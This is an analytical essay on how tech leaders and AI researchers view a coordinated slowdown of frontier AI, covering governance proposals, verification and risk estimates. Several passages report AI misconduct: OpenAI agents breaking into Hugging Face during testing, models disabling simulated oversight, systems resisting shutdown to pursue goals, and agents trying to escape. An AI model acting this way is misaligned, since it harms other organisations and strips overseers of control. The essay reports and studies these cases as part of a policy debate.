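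Hassabis has used the CERN comparison for two different projects. In 2023 he meant a laboratory for safety research, which could operate alongside the commercial race without slowing it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he had always dreamed of an international collaboration in which the world's best minds would "do the final steps" to AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the answer. The joint project would have to replace the race, so Google, its rivals and China would have to give up their own attempts to build AGI. The safety laboratory is level 2 on the scale at most, while the joint project would be at least level 3 if states enforced it.

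Of the three institutions, only the IAEA checks whether countries are keeping a promise. A country that has agreed not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using measurements, seals and cameras. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it. Inspectors could track AI chips in a similar way.

The IAEA is a worse model in terms of whom it inspects. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five countries, including the United States and China, as nuclear-weapon states, and inspectors see only the civilian nuclear sites these states offer. An AI agency would need to inspect American and Chinese laboratories above all. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an AI slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons.

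### From a worldwide pause to a Wall Street regulator

In January 2026, when shortages of memory chips and a decline in openly published research were slowing AI progress, Hassabis said it "may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. At Davos he wished for "a slightly slower pace", Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The journalist Emily Chang then asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies around the world were willing. He replied, "I think so," but added that "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

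Chang's question assumed away the objection that only a few companies would stop, but not his other objection, that better chips would make the race worse afterward. He didn't return to that one. He may have changed his mind, or he may not have been describing a pause. In the collaboration he went on to describe, development continues in one place under scientific control, so there is no point at which a pause ends and everyone starts again.

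Six months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a plan that one government could begin alone. It called for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily share these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

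The testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety measures. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have it working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Axios noted that Amodei's proposed federal agency would be stricter because it could block a release from its first day.

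Testing a model before release comes too late for one danger Hassabis lists, self-improving systems. He expects these to need robust safeguards, but a company can use a new model to help build the next one long before it plans to sell either. The standards body could catch this only if its power to coordinate a slowdown also covered work inside the companies.

The plan is also in some tension with what he said at Davos in January, when he thought a pause would be useless even if the whole West agreed to it. By July he wanted an American body that could coordinate a slowdown. He would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, but the body would rely mainly on controlling access to the American market, so it could be ignored by a Chinese developer that sells nothing there. His answer seems to be that the American effort would be a starting point for shared international standards.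 That is a reasonable way to begin, but in proposing it he concedes that a partial agreement may be worth having.

His sense of urgency had grown in the meantime. In January he thought AGI was still 5 to 10 years away, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), and in July he wrote that it was "probably only a few short years away". (Five years would fit both descriptions.)

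On December 1 Hassabis reposted a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spoken to him and to Amodei the previous weekend. 凤凰网科技's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026) reported that Hassabis called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential. Burnham wants countries to agree that independent experts should check on developers and that developers should report incidents quickly, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposal is level 2 because it would not limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

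### Suleyman and containment

Suleyman's main statement on the subject is *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. In it he discusses containment, which he defines as the ability to monitor a technology, restrict it and if necessary shut it down. He argues that useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, whatever their inventors or rulers wanted. He considers nuclear weapons a partial exception, largely because they are so expensive and difficult to make, and he expects AI and synthetic biology to soon be cheap and easy by comparison.

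He also fears that a state able to stop every dangerous use of AI would need to watch nearly everything its citizens did, so failing to contain AI and containing it completely could both end in disaster. He looks for a narrow path between the two through many partial measures, such as audits, technical safety research, control over the supply of chips, and treaties. Much of the danger he describes comes from people misusing powerful tools, for example to engineer a disease. As with Altman's bioweapon warning, that means mass death but not necessarily extinction.

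In August 2023 Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer turned this into a plan for global institutions in the Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They wanted a scientific panel like the IPCC, as Hassabis did two months later. They wanted the United States and China to manage their rivalry with methods from arms control, including monitoring of advanced chips and data centers. They also proposed a board to respond when AI threatened international stability. Their model was the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks and regulators from the major economies coordinate without a treaty. AI companies would take part, since they control so much of the technology.

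The arms-control part could reach level 3 if the two countries agreed on a limit for the monitors to check. The rest is level 1 or 2. Bremmer and Suleyman also said AI governance must be "impermeable", because a single country or company outside the rules could release something that spreads everywhere.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft would build "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that stays within set limits and serves people, often by specializing in a field such as medicine, rather than an autonomous system with no fixed bounds. By the industry's usual definition, an AI that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis but can do little else isn't superintelligence. If Microsoft keeps to such systems, it will avoid much of the danger from loss of control. But one company's design choice does nothing to stop a competitor from building the unlimited kind,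 so it isn't enough by the standard that he and Bremmer set in 2023. He probably sees this himself. When Fortune (2026) described the growing support for Hassabis's standards body in July 2026, it named Suleyman first.

### "If everyone does"

| | Risk accepted | Level of agreement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity, with no date (2024) | Up to 3, by endorsing Amodei's plan | In 2023, that a pause be realistic |
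| Hassabis | Above zero, with no figure | 2 in his July 2026 plan, 3 or more for the joint project | That the whole world agree, at least on minimum standards |
| Suleyman | Catastrophe, with no figure | 2, perhaps 3 between the United States and China | That the rules leave no gaps |

Of the three, Musk accepts the highest stated risk and offers the least detailed remedy, while Hassabis accepts the lowest and offers the most detailed. All three, including Suleyman, set a condition that other people have to meet.

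The newsletter writer Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, called Hassabis's answer at Davos "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Until they do, a company will keep building whether or not it would honor such a promise.

Suppose a company would rather everyone paused than everyone raced, but would rather race than pause alone. Whether it would keep a promise to pause depends on how it compares everyone pausing with racing alone while the others pause. If it prefers that everyone pause, it will stop as soon as it is sure that the others have stopped, and an agreement needs only good verification. If it prefers to race alone, it will cheat when it can, and the agreement also needs penalties. Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, which strictly means the second case, but the executives' own words imply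 the first. We can't tell from their conduct which is true, because nobody has yet been in a position to race alone.

Even sincere promises to stop if others stop can leave every developer racing. If Google would stop once xAI stopped, and xAI would stop once Google did, both could continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. Getting every developer to join a pause is also difficult. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of joining, independently of one another, the chance of all ten joining would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

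An executive who promises to pause if others do could make that promise testable by naming the companies and countries that must join and the evidence that would convince him they had stopped. Hassabis has done neither, but he drafted a proposal for a standards body and discussed it with the Trump administration, which is some evidence that he wants the conditions for a pause to be met. Musk's forecasts for Grok 5 are evidence that Musk does not, unless he expects to be in a better position to ask for a slowdown once he is ahead.

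## Which executives and investors reject a coordinated slowdown, and which support one?

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has not promised to pause if others do. Three days after Amodei's September essay, he wrote that each AI company should set its own pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same day that companies should "run as fast as they can". The investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel had objected to AI safety rules for longer and in stronger terms. Their reasons differ. Huang denies that AI could end humanity, Zuckerberg trusts the market to deal with whatever risk there is, and Thiel fears efforts to control the risk more than the risk itself.

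### Zuckerberg and the market for safe AI

In July 2017, about a week after Musk warned the state governors, Zuckerberg said in a live video that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". They were on opposite sides again in September 2026, when Musk endorsed Amodei. Days earlier, according to ifeng's Chinese commentary *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), Musk had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's extinction warning as a "psy op".

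In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one. He conceded that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. A year earlier he had argued that open release was the safer course, so he has become more cautious about openness while remaining as optimistic as ever about the technology.

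Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2026 that AI companies have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that he also cited the companies' "significant liability" for harm and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Later that month, he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination".

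The Muse delay is some evidence that a company will give up sales for safety without an agreement. But customers punish only the failures they notice and suffer from. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. A customer who wants help with a bioweapon won't punish a company whose agent provides it. Customers also never see the models that a company uses only internally.

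Liability fills part of this gap because outsiders can sue, but it works slowly. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about harm to children and teenagers. Meta's platforms had been on the market for well over a decade by then. Because nobody would be left to sue, liability gives a company no reason to avoid causing extinction beyond its own wish to survive.

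Zuckerberg wants companies to commit most of their computing power to serving people rather than to racing toward recursive self-improvement. If they all did so, it would be a kind of pacing. But he leaves the choice to each company, and a company that thinks its rivals are racing has a reason to race too. *Pacing the Frontier*, which some Meta employees signed in July, describes this pressure.

### Is the risk too speculative?

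Huang told Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). In September he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. The September estimate doesn't contradict Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years, unless Hubinger expects the danger to come before 2031.

Three days after that interview aired in full, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said the number was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) pointed out that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang is right that nobody has measured this probability, but if the evidence is too thin to support 10%, it is also too thin to support his own number, zero, which is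 a far more confident claim.

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone is a category error. He wrote that AI is code that people write and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive. He also asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

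The argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on AI having a survival instinct, because staying switched on would help a system achieve almost any goal. This part of the argument is testable, and the evidence for it has grown since 2023, including models that disabled simulated oversight and the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a powerful misaligned system would lead to everyone's death, so it is fair to call that last part speculative, though the word is outdated for the earlier part.

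Huang also points to failed forecasts. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later radiology jobs were at a record high, and Huang thinks the forecast worsened a shortage of doctors by discouraging people from entering the field, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026). His other example, a forecast that AI would write 90% of code, is weaker because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. That forecast was wrong more about when this would happen than about whether it would, and if a forecast of catastrophe were wrong in the same way, the catastrophe would still happen, only later.

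Huang consistently tells each company to stop if its own product is unsafe and otherwise to go as fast as it can. He doesn't accept that the race itself could make every company less safe. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, accuses him of hardening his position after he said at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. But Huang made that remark in mid-September, only days before the CBS excerpt, and the two statements are compatible.

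Huang and Amodei disagree less about oversight than their quarrel suggests. At the same summit, Huang proposed that several independent organizations assess the frontier companies, as auditors check a company's accounts. He also thinks existing law is enough, but public companies hire auditors largely because the law requires it, so his proposal would probably need a new law.

### What a delay would cost

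Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The same reasoning applies to economic growth, since delay would also postpone any new medicines and industries AI would produce.

This cost is real, and supporters of a slowdown often pass over it. It can be compared with the benefit. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year delay costs the lives of 10% of them, or 6 million people. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. (This leaves out economic growth, which counts against the delay, and future generations, which count for it.)

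Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety research could remove even a hundredth of it should accept the delay, while someone who agrees with Huang that the risk is zero should reject it. The argument about lives therefore depends mostly on how large the risk is, but also on whether the delay makes people safer. If companies learned nothing during the year, Andreessen would be right at almost any level of risk.

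On growth, Amodei replied that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of what the technology could already be worth, so they could keep finding uses for existing models while frontier models improved more slowly. This argument works well for office software but is less convincing for diseases that no existing model can help cure. Amodei himself gives such diseases as a reason to reject a complete stop.

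### Bootleggers and world government

Andreessen also compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thought some chief executives were like the bootleggers, because they would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and free, openly published models. He wanted to let large companies build as fast as they liked, but he didn't want the government to protect them as a cartel.

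Huang has a similar suspicion about the companies calling for a slowdown. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*. He is partly right, because rivals who agree to limit their products may need relief from antitrust law. But by November Amodei was also asking for much stricter law. His plan would leave companies liable for harm and let the government block even an internal training run, a power Parekh calls close to "a license to train". The first run blocked might be Anthropic's own, so it is hard to see the plan as a way to protect the company.

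The concern that a coordinated slowdown would act as a cartel is more serious if the leading companies agree only among themselves. They could then slow down and keep their advantage over everyone else, and investors could not easily tell whether the companies were being cautious or had agreed not to compete. Independent checks and a rule that applies only above a high threshold would reduce this risk.

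Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, objects to the enforcement a slowdown would require. In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that a figure like the biblical Antichrist could take power by talking endlessly about existential risk and promising to prevent it. He developed the idea in lectures in San Francisco that year. In closed-door talks in Nashville in October 2026, he described AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government" and accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

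Others have raised this concern without the theology. Altman and his co-founders thought that stopping superintelligence might take a global surveillance regime, and Suleyman feared a state that watched everyone. Stricter limits increase the danger. Inspectors would need wide powers to enforce the limits that Scher and colleagues want, which cover even small stocks of chips and some research. If the limit applied only to the largest data centers, they would need to watch only a few enormous buildings.

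An agreement between states isn't a government, because states can leave it. In 2002 the United States left a 1972 treaty on missile defenses after giving six months' notice, and nobody could stop it. Thiel also has to weigh the risk of tyranny under an agreement against the risk of tyranny without one. If superintelligence gives its owner the kind of power Amodei expects, the winner of an unrestricted race might be able to rule without consent.

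Thiel has changed his position more than anyone else discussed here. He was an important early donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, and in 2015 he was among the first backers of OpenAI, which then presented itself as a safety-minded nonprofit. He may have decided that the cause he funded has become dangerous, but his early support shows that he once took the risk seriously enough to fund work on it.

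### China, open models and smuggled chips

Andreessen ended his 2023 essay by calling Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and arguing that American companies should respond by building as fast as possible. Huang similarly began the policy argument in his written Senate testimony of December 3, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, with "America must win the global AI competition." The testimony does not mention extinction or a slowdown.

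He set out three principles. American technology should underlie the world's AI infrastructure, the United States should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models, which anyone can download and modify, are important to innovation and help researchers study safety. He has long used the first principle to argue for selling to China. In May 2025 he called American export controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to build their own chips. He now calls complying with such controls essential to national security and leaves the policy to the government. He also acknowledged that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" where Nvidia stood in geopolitics.

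Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of spending years raising the company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

Fear of China is a good argument against slowing down alone, but not against an agreement that China keeps. It is also hard to reconcile with support for open models, because once a company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can use them and no later agreement can recall them. Vinod Khosla, an investor who shares Andreessen's worry about China, made this point to Andreessen in 2024 by asking whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Huang can answer that secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding a model's faults. Both points are right, and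 which matters more depends on how dangerous the particular model is.

The stronger objection is that nobody could verify a deal. Huang gave skeptics evidence for this, though he didn't draw the conclusion himself. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He added in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the United States can't keep track of chips designed by its own company, a treaty that depends on counting them looks doubtful.

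### Wenger's cap on data centers

Albert Wenger, a managing partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The same week, he published *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* on his blog, Continuations, proposing that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Wenger thinks states can verify a limit on something that large. The statement is level 4 on the scale, while his plan is level 3 because it would delay superintelligence without banning it.

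The plan adapts three methods from nuclear inspections. Each country would declare its data centers of a gigawatt or more, which satellites can find by their size, power lines and heat. An agency would track processors and memory from the few companies that make them to the sites. Inspectors would visit routinely, and at short notice if they suspected a violation. Smuggling is a smaller problem at this scale because a gigawatt site holds around half a million chips, at about 2 kilowatts each including cooling, and anyone who smuggled in that many would still have to hide the power supply.

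Wenger says nuclear verification has held for more than fifty years. This overstates its record, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But the treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and Wenger likewise wants only a delay.

How long a delay depends on what else improves. Suppose that without a cap, data-center power doubles every year while chips do 40% more work per watt. Total computing capacity then grows 2.8 times a year, or about 22 times in three years. If the cap allowed no new power at all and owners replaced all their chips every year, capacity would still grow 1.4 times a year. That is 2.7 times in three years, and it would take a little over nine years to reach the 22-fold increase. (The growth rates are assumptions, and better training methods would shorten the delay.)

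Companies could get around the cap in several ways besides replacing chips. Existing data centers would stay, so a company that now uses 80% of its chips to serve customers could switch those chips to research and have five times as much research capacity without building anything. Ten sites of 0.9 gigawatts would add 9 gigawatts, and none would be large enough to have to be declared. Wenger would let other countries build more to serve their own populations, but American or Chinese companies might rent that capacity, as Chinese developers reportedly do in Southeast Asia.

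Negotiators could close these gaps by limiting chips as well as power, counting rented capacity and lowering the threshold. Each change would require more inspectors in more places and take away some of the simplicity that makes the plan attractive. The current plan would also favor whoever already has the most data centers, which is a version of Andreessen's complaint about incumbents.

Wenger thinks every AI company would benefit from a coordinated slowdown, because their customers are years away from making full use of current models and the race forces the companies to keep spending. He concedes that a slowdown would probably cause the stock market to fall, but he prefers a managed fall now to a worse one later.

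### Schmidt, Hoffman and Khosla

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, rejected the proposed six-month pause in 2023 because he thought it would benefit China. That October he and Suleyman called for a scientific panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In March 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who soon afterward became Meta's chief AI officer. They opposed an American crash program to build superintelligence, arguing that China might respond with sabotage.

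They expected the two powers to deter each other, with each ready to disable a project that threatened to give the other dominance, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centers. This could restrain a race without a treaty. But a state would have to know enough about its rival's projects to judge when to strike, and much of that knowledge would also help it verify an agreement. Mistakes would be far more dangerous under deterrence than under an agreement, since a false alarm could start a war and not just a diplomatic dispute. Schmidt has moved from wanting to outrun China to wanting a stable balance with it.

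Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has been more consistent. In *Superagency*, his 2025 book with Greg Beato, he argues for releasing AI early to many people and correcting faults as they appear. He accepts that AI carries serious risks but says it could also reduce others, such as pandemics and asteroid strikes, so people should judge AI by its effect on total risk. That is sensible, but it supports speed only if the other dangers are urgent. An asteroid capable of killing everyone is so rare that waiting a year for better defenses adds almost no risk. Pandemics are a better example, although AI may also help someone start one.

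Khosla's position has barely changed. He thinks humans could lose control of AI, but he considers losing the AI race to China a much greater danger, so he opposes both a slowdown and the open release of the strongest models.

### Who gains and who loses?

| Person | View of a coordinated slowdown | Main financial interest | Likely effect of a slowdown | Steady? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Against | Meta | Harder to catch up if limits bind everyone | Yes, except on open models |
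| Huang | Against | Nvidia | Fewer chip sales if limits cover computing power | Yes on extinction; less so on export controls |
| Andreessen | Against | Stakes in AI start-ups | Slower growth, costs of new rules | Yes |
| Thiel | Against | Palantir and stakes in technology companies | Slower growth | No |
| Khosla | Against | An early stake in OpenAI | Slower growth, but a safer lead | Yes |
| Hoffman | Against a pause | Stakes in AI start-ups | Slower growth | Yes |
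| Schmidt | Between | Google shares, an early stake in Anthropic | Mixed | No |
| Wenger | For | Stakes in technology start-ups | Falling share prices | One plan, from 2026 |
| Amodei | For | Anthropic | Slower growth, but a safer lead | No, changed in 2026 |

Critics on both sides have cited these interests in their arguments. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg objects because Meta is still catching up. The ifeng commentary applies similar reasoning to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose by $17 billion in May 2026 but by only $5 billion in July, to about $65 billion. It argues that a company whose growth is leveling off has a reason to want its rivals to slow down too. The commentary concludes that the danger may be real and that the leaders may also want to make their lead permanent.

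That seems right, and it applies equally to the opponents. Most people in the table hold the view that suits their investments, so we can't tell who is correct from their motives. Wenger is a partial exception, since he expects his plan to lower share prices.

Huang's financial interest in the debate is mixed. Parekh points out that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas the capability thresholds that Amodei now prefers would not. Nvidia could also make money from fear of AI. Huang has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to generate business for the cybersecurity industry, and on September 28, 2026, Nvidia released a security platform that isolates AI agents and shuts them down if they try to escape. The platform runs partly on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia said it could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

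## How far do AI researchers disagree about the risk and the remedy?

Academic researchers usually have less money at stake than investors do, but they disagree about the danger just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists risk estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The estimate for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is over 95%. The list doesn't define the event or give a time limit for any of these estimates. Different definitions may explain some of the smaller gaps between researchers, but they are unlikely to explain a nearly 10,000-fold difference.

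In the table, a dash means that the person's answer is unknown.

| Researcher | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" (September 2026); 10–20% (October 2026) | Extinction | 10 years; coming decades | Proof of safety before release, global rules |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (2023) | A "catastrophic" outcome | None | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
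| Stuart Russell | – | Loss of control | – | Developers show that a system is safe first |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom" | None | A worldwide halt |
| Nate Soares | Near certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Extinction | None | A worldwide halt |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | None | Rules for products, not research |
| Andrew Ng | – | Extinction | – | Rules for uses, not models |
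| Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan | Reject such estimates | – | – | Resilience |
| Jacob Coxon | None of his own | Everyone's death | End of the decade | Companies should not decide alone |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% (September 2026) | Everyone's death | 10 years | – |

### Hinton's shrinking horizon

Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the method behind current AI. He left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Fortune (2023) quoted him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and pool what they learned by sharing their weights, while people have to explain things to each other in words.

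That year Hinton put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, and he raised the figure a year later, according to ifeng. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC on September 9, 2026, that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". He added that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, though he thought 1% would be silly. His time frame has changed more than his percentage. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

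A month later Hinton told the Guardian that the chance of extinction was 10–20% over the coming decades. This doesn't fit well with the September figure. If the risk is 10% in the first decade and stays at that rate, it reaches 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, after three decades. Hinton may expect the danger to fall after the first ten years, but more likely he isn't calculating this finely. He said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over.

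That is a reasonable answer to Jensen Huang's complaint that the number isn't scientific, because Hinton's argument no longer depends on its being scientific. It also means that calculations can't rely much on his percentage. The car analogy describes the risk better than the remedy, because a passenger can avoid the danger by refusing the ride, whereas a country that gives up AI is still exposed to whatever other countries build.

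Hinton thinks AI could turn on people even without a human villain, because it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In November he also warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). A disaster like Chernobyl would not be extinction, so this warning should not count as another estimate of extinction risk.

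### Bengio, Russell and the case for near certainty

Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also changed his mind in 2023 and gave his 20% estimate that year. He has since signed calls for political remedies and worked on a technical one. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If it works, such a system could help people check more dangerous ones, but it would not stop anyone from building them.

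In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell made a case for the risk that doesn't depend on estimating its probability. He argued that a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, while one that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them, because their attempt is evidence that it has made a mistake. Russell therefore wants developers to build in that uncertainty and to show that a system is safe before they release it.

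Yudkowsky and Soares, who now runs MIRI, go much further. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. This claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at 5% if they were confident that governments would stop the technology in time. Yudkowsky's figure of over 95% therefore also reflects his view that governments and companies are very unlikely to stop it.

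To build superintelligence sooner, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization that became MIRI in 2000. Within a few years he had decided that superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

### Three kinds of doubt

LeCun thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, through years of gradual improvement.

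Engineers improved jet engines partly by studying the ones that failed. That method works only if people survive the failures, and Hinton told the Guardian that AI is unique because humanity gets no second chance if it takes over. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives some support to both LeCun and Hinton. The failure hurt nobody and taught the companies a good deal, as LeCun would expect. But the agents carried out the attack during a test, before OpenAI had decided whether the models were fit to release.

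Ng, who led AI teams at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he said he could not see how AI posed any meaningful risk of extinction, and he accused large companies of encouraging the fear to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. The Mars comparison depends on the problem being too far away to plan for, so it is less convincing now that the leading companies are warning that they may be close to automating their own research. His suspicion of the companies' motives doesn't depend on timing, but it can't explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google to give the same warning.

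Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to numerical estimates of extinction risk. In a 2024 essay they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability either by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, and that neither is possible for extinction by AI. They consider the existing estimates personal feelings expressed as percentages, too weak a basis for restricting what people may do. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they instead proposed making society more resilient, for example with better defenses against cyberattacks, which would help whatever the true risk is.

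Their criticism of the numbers is persuasive, but it doesn't favor inaction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of a well-known survey of AI researchers, points out that any policy relies on guesses about the future. A government that leaves AI companies alone is relying on an estimate too, even if nobody has written it down. Resilience is a good answer to hackers and many engineered diseases, but less obviously to an AI system that can outthink whoever designs the defenses.

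### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because he thought it was more cautious. He now wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

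According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said many executives choose careful words in public to sound reasonable but express fear in private.

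Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could say the same. The figure of more than 10% came from Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied that Coxon was correct. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) mistakenly attributed the figure to Coxon.

Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc took him to mean that the company was not on a path to finding a plan, which is a little stronger than what Hubinger wrote. Hubinger's statement is still striking because he is responsible for the work. It also partly supports Coxon's claim about private fears, though one colleague's agreement can't show how common they are.

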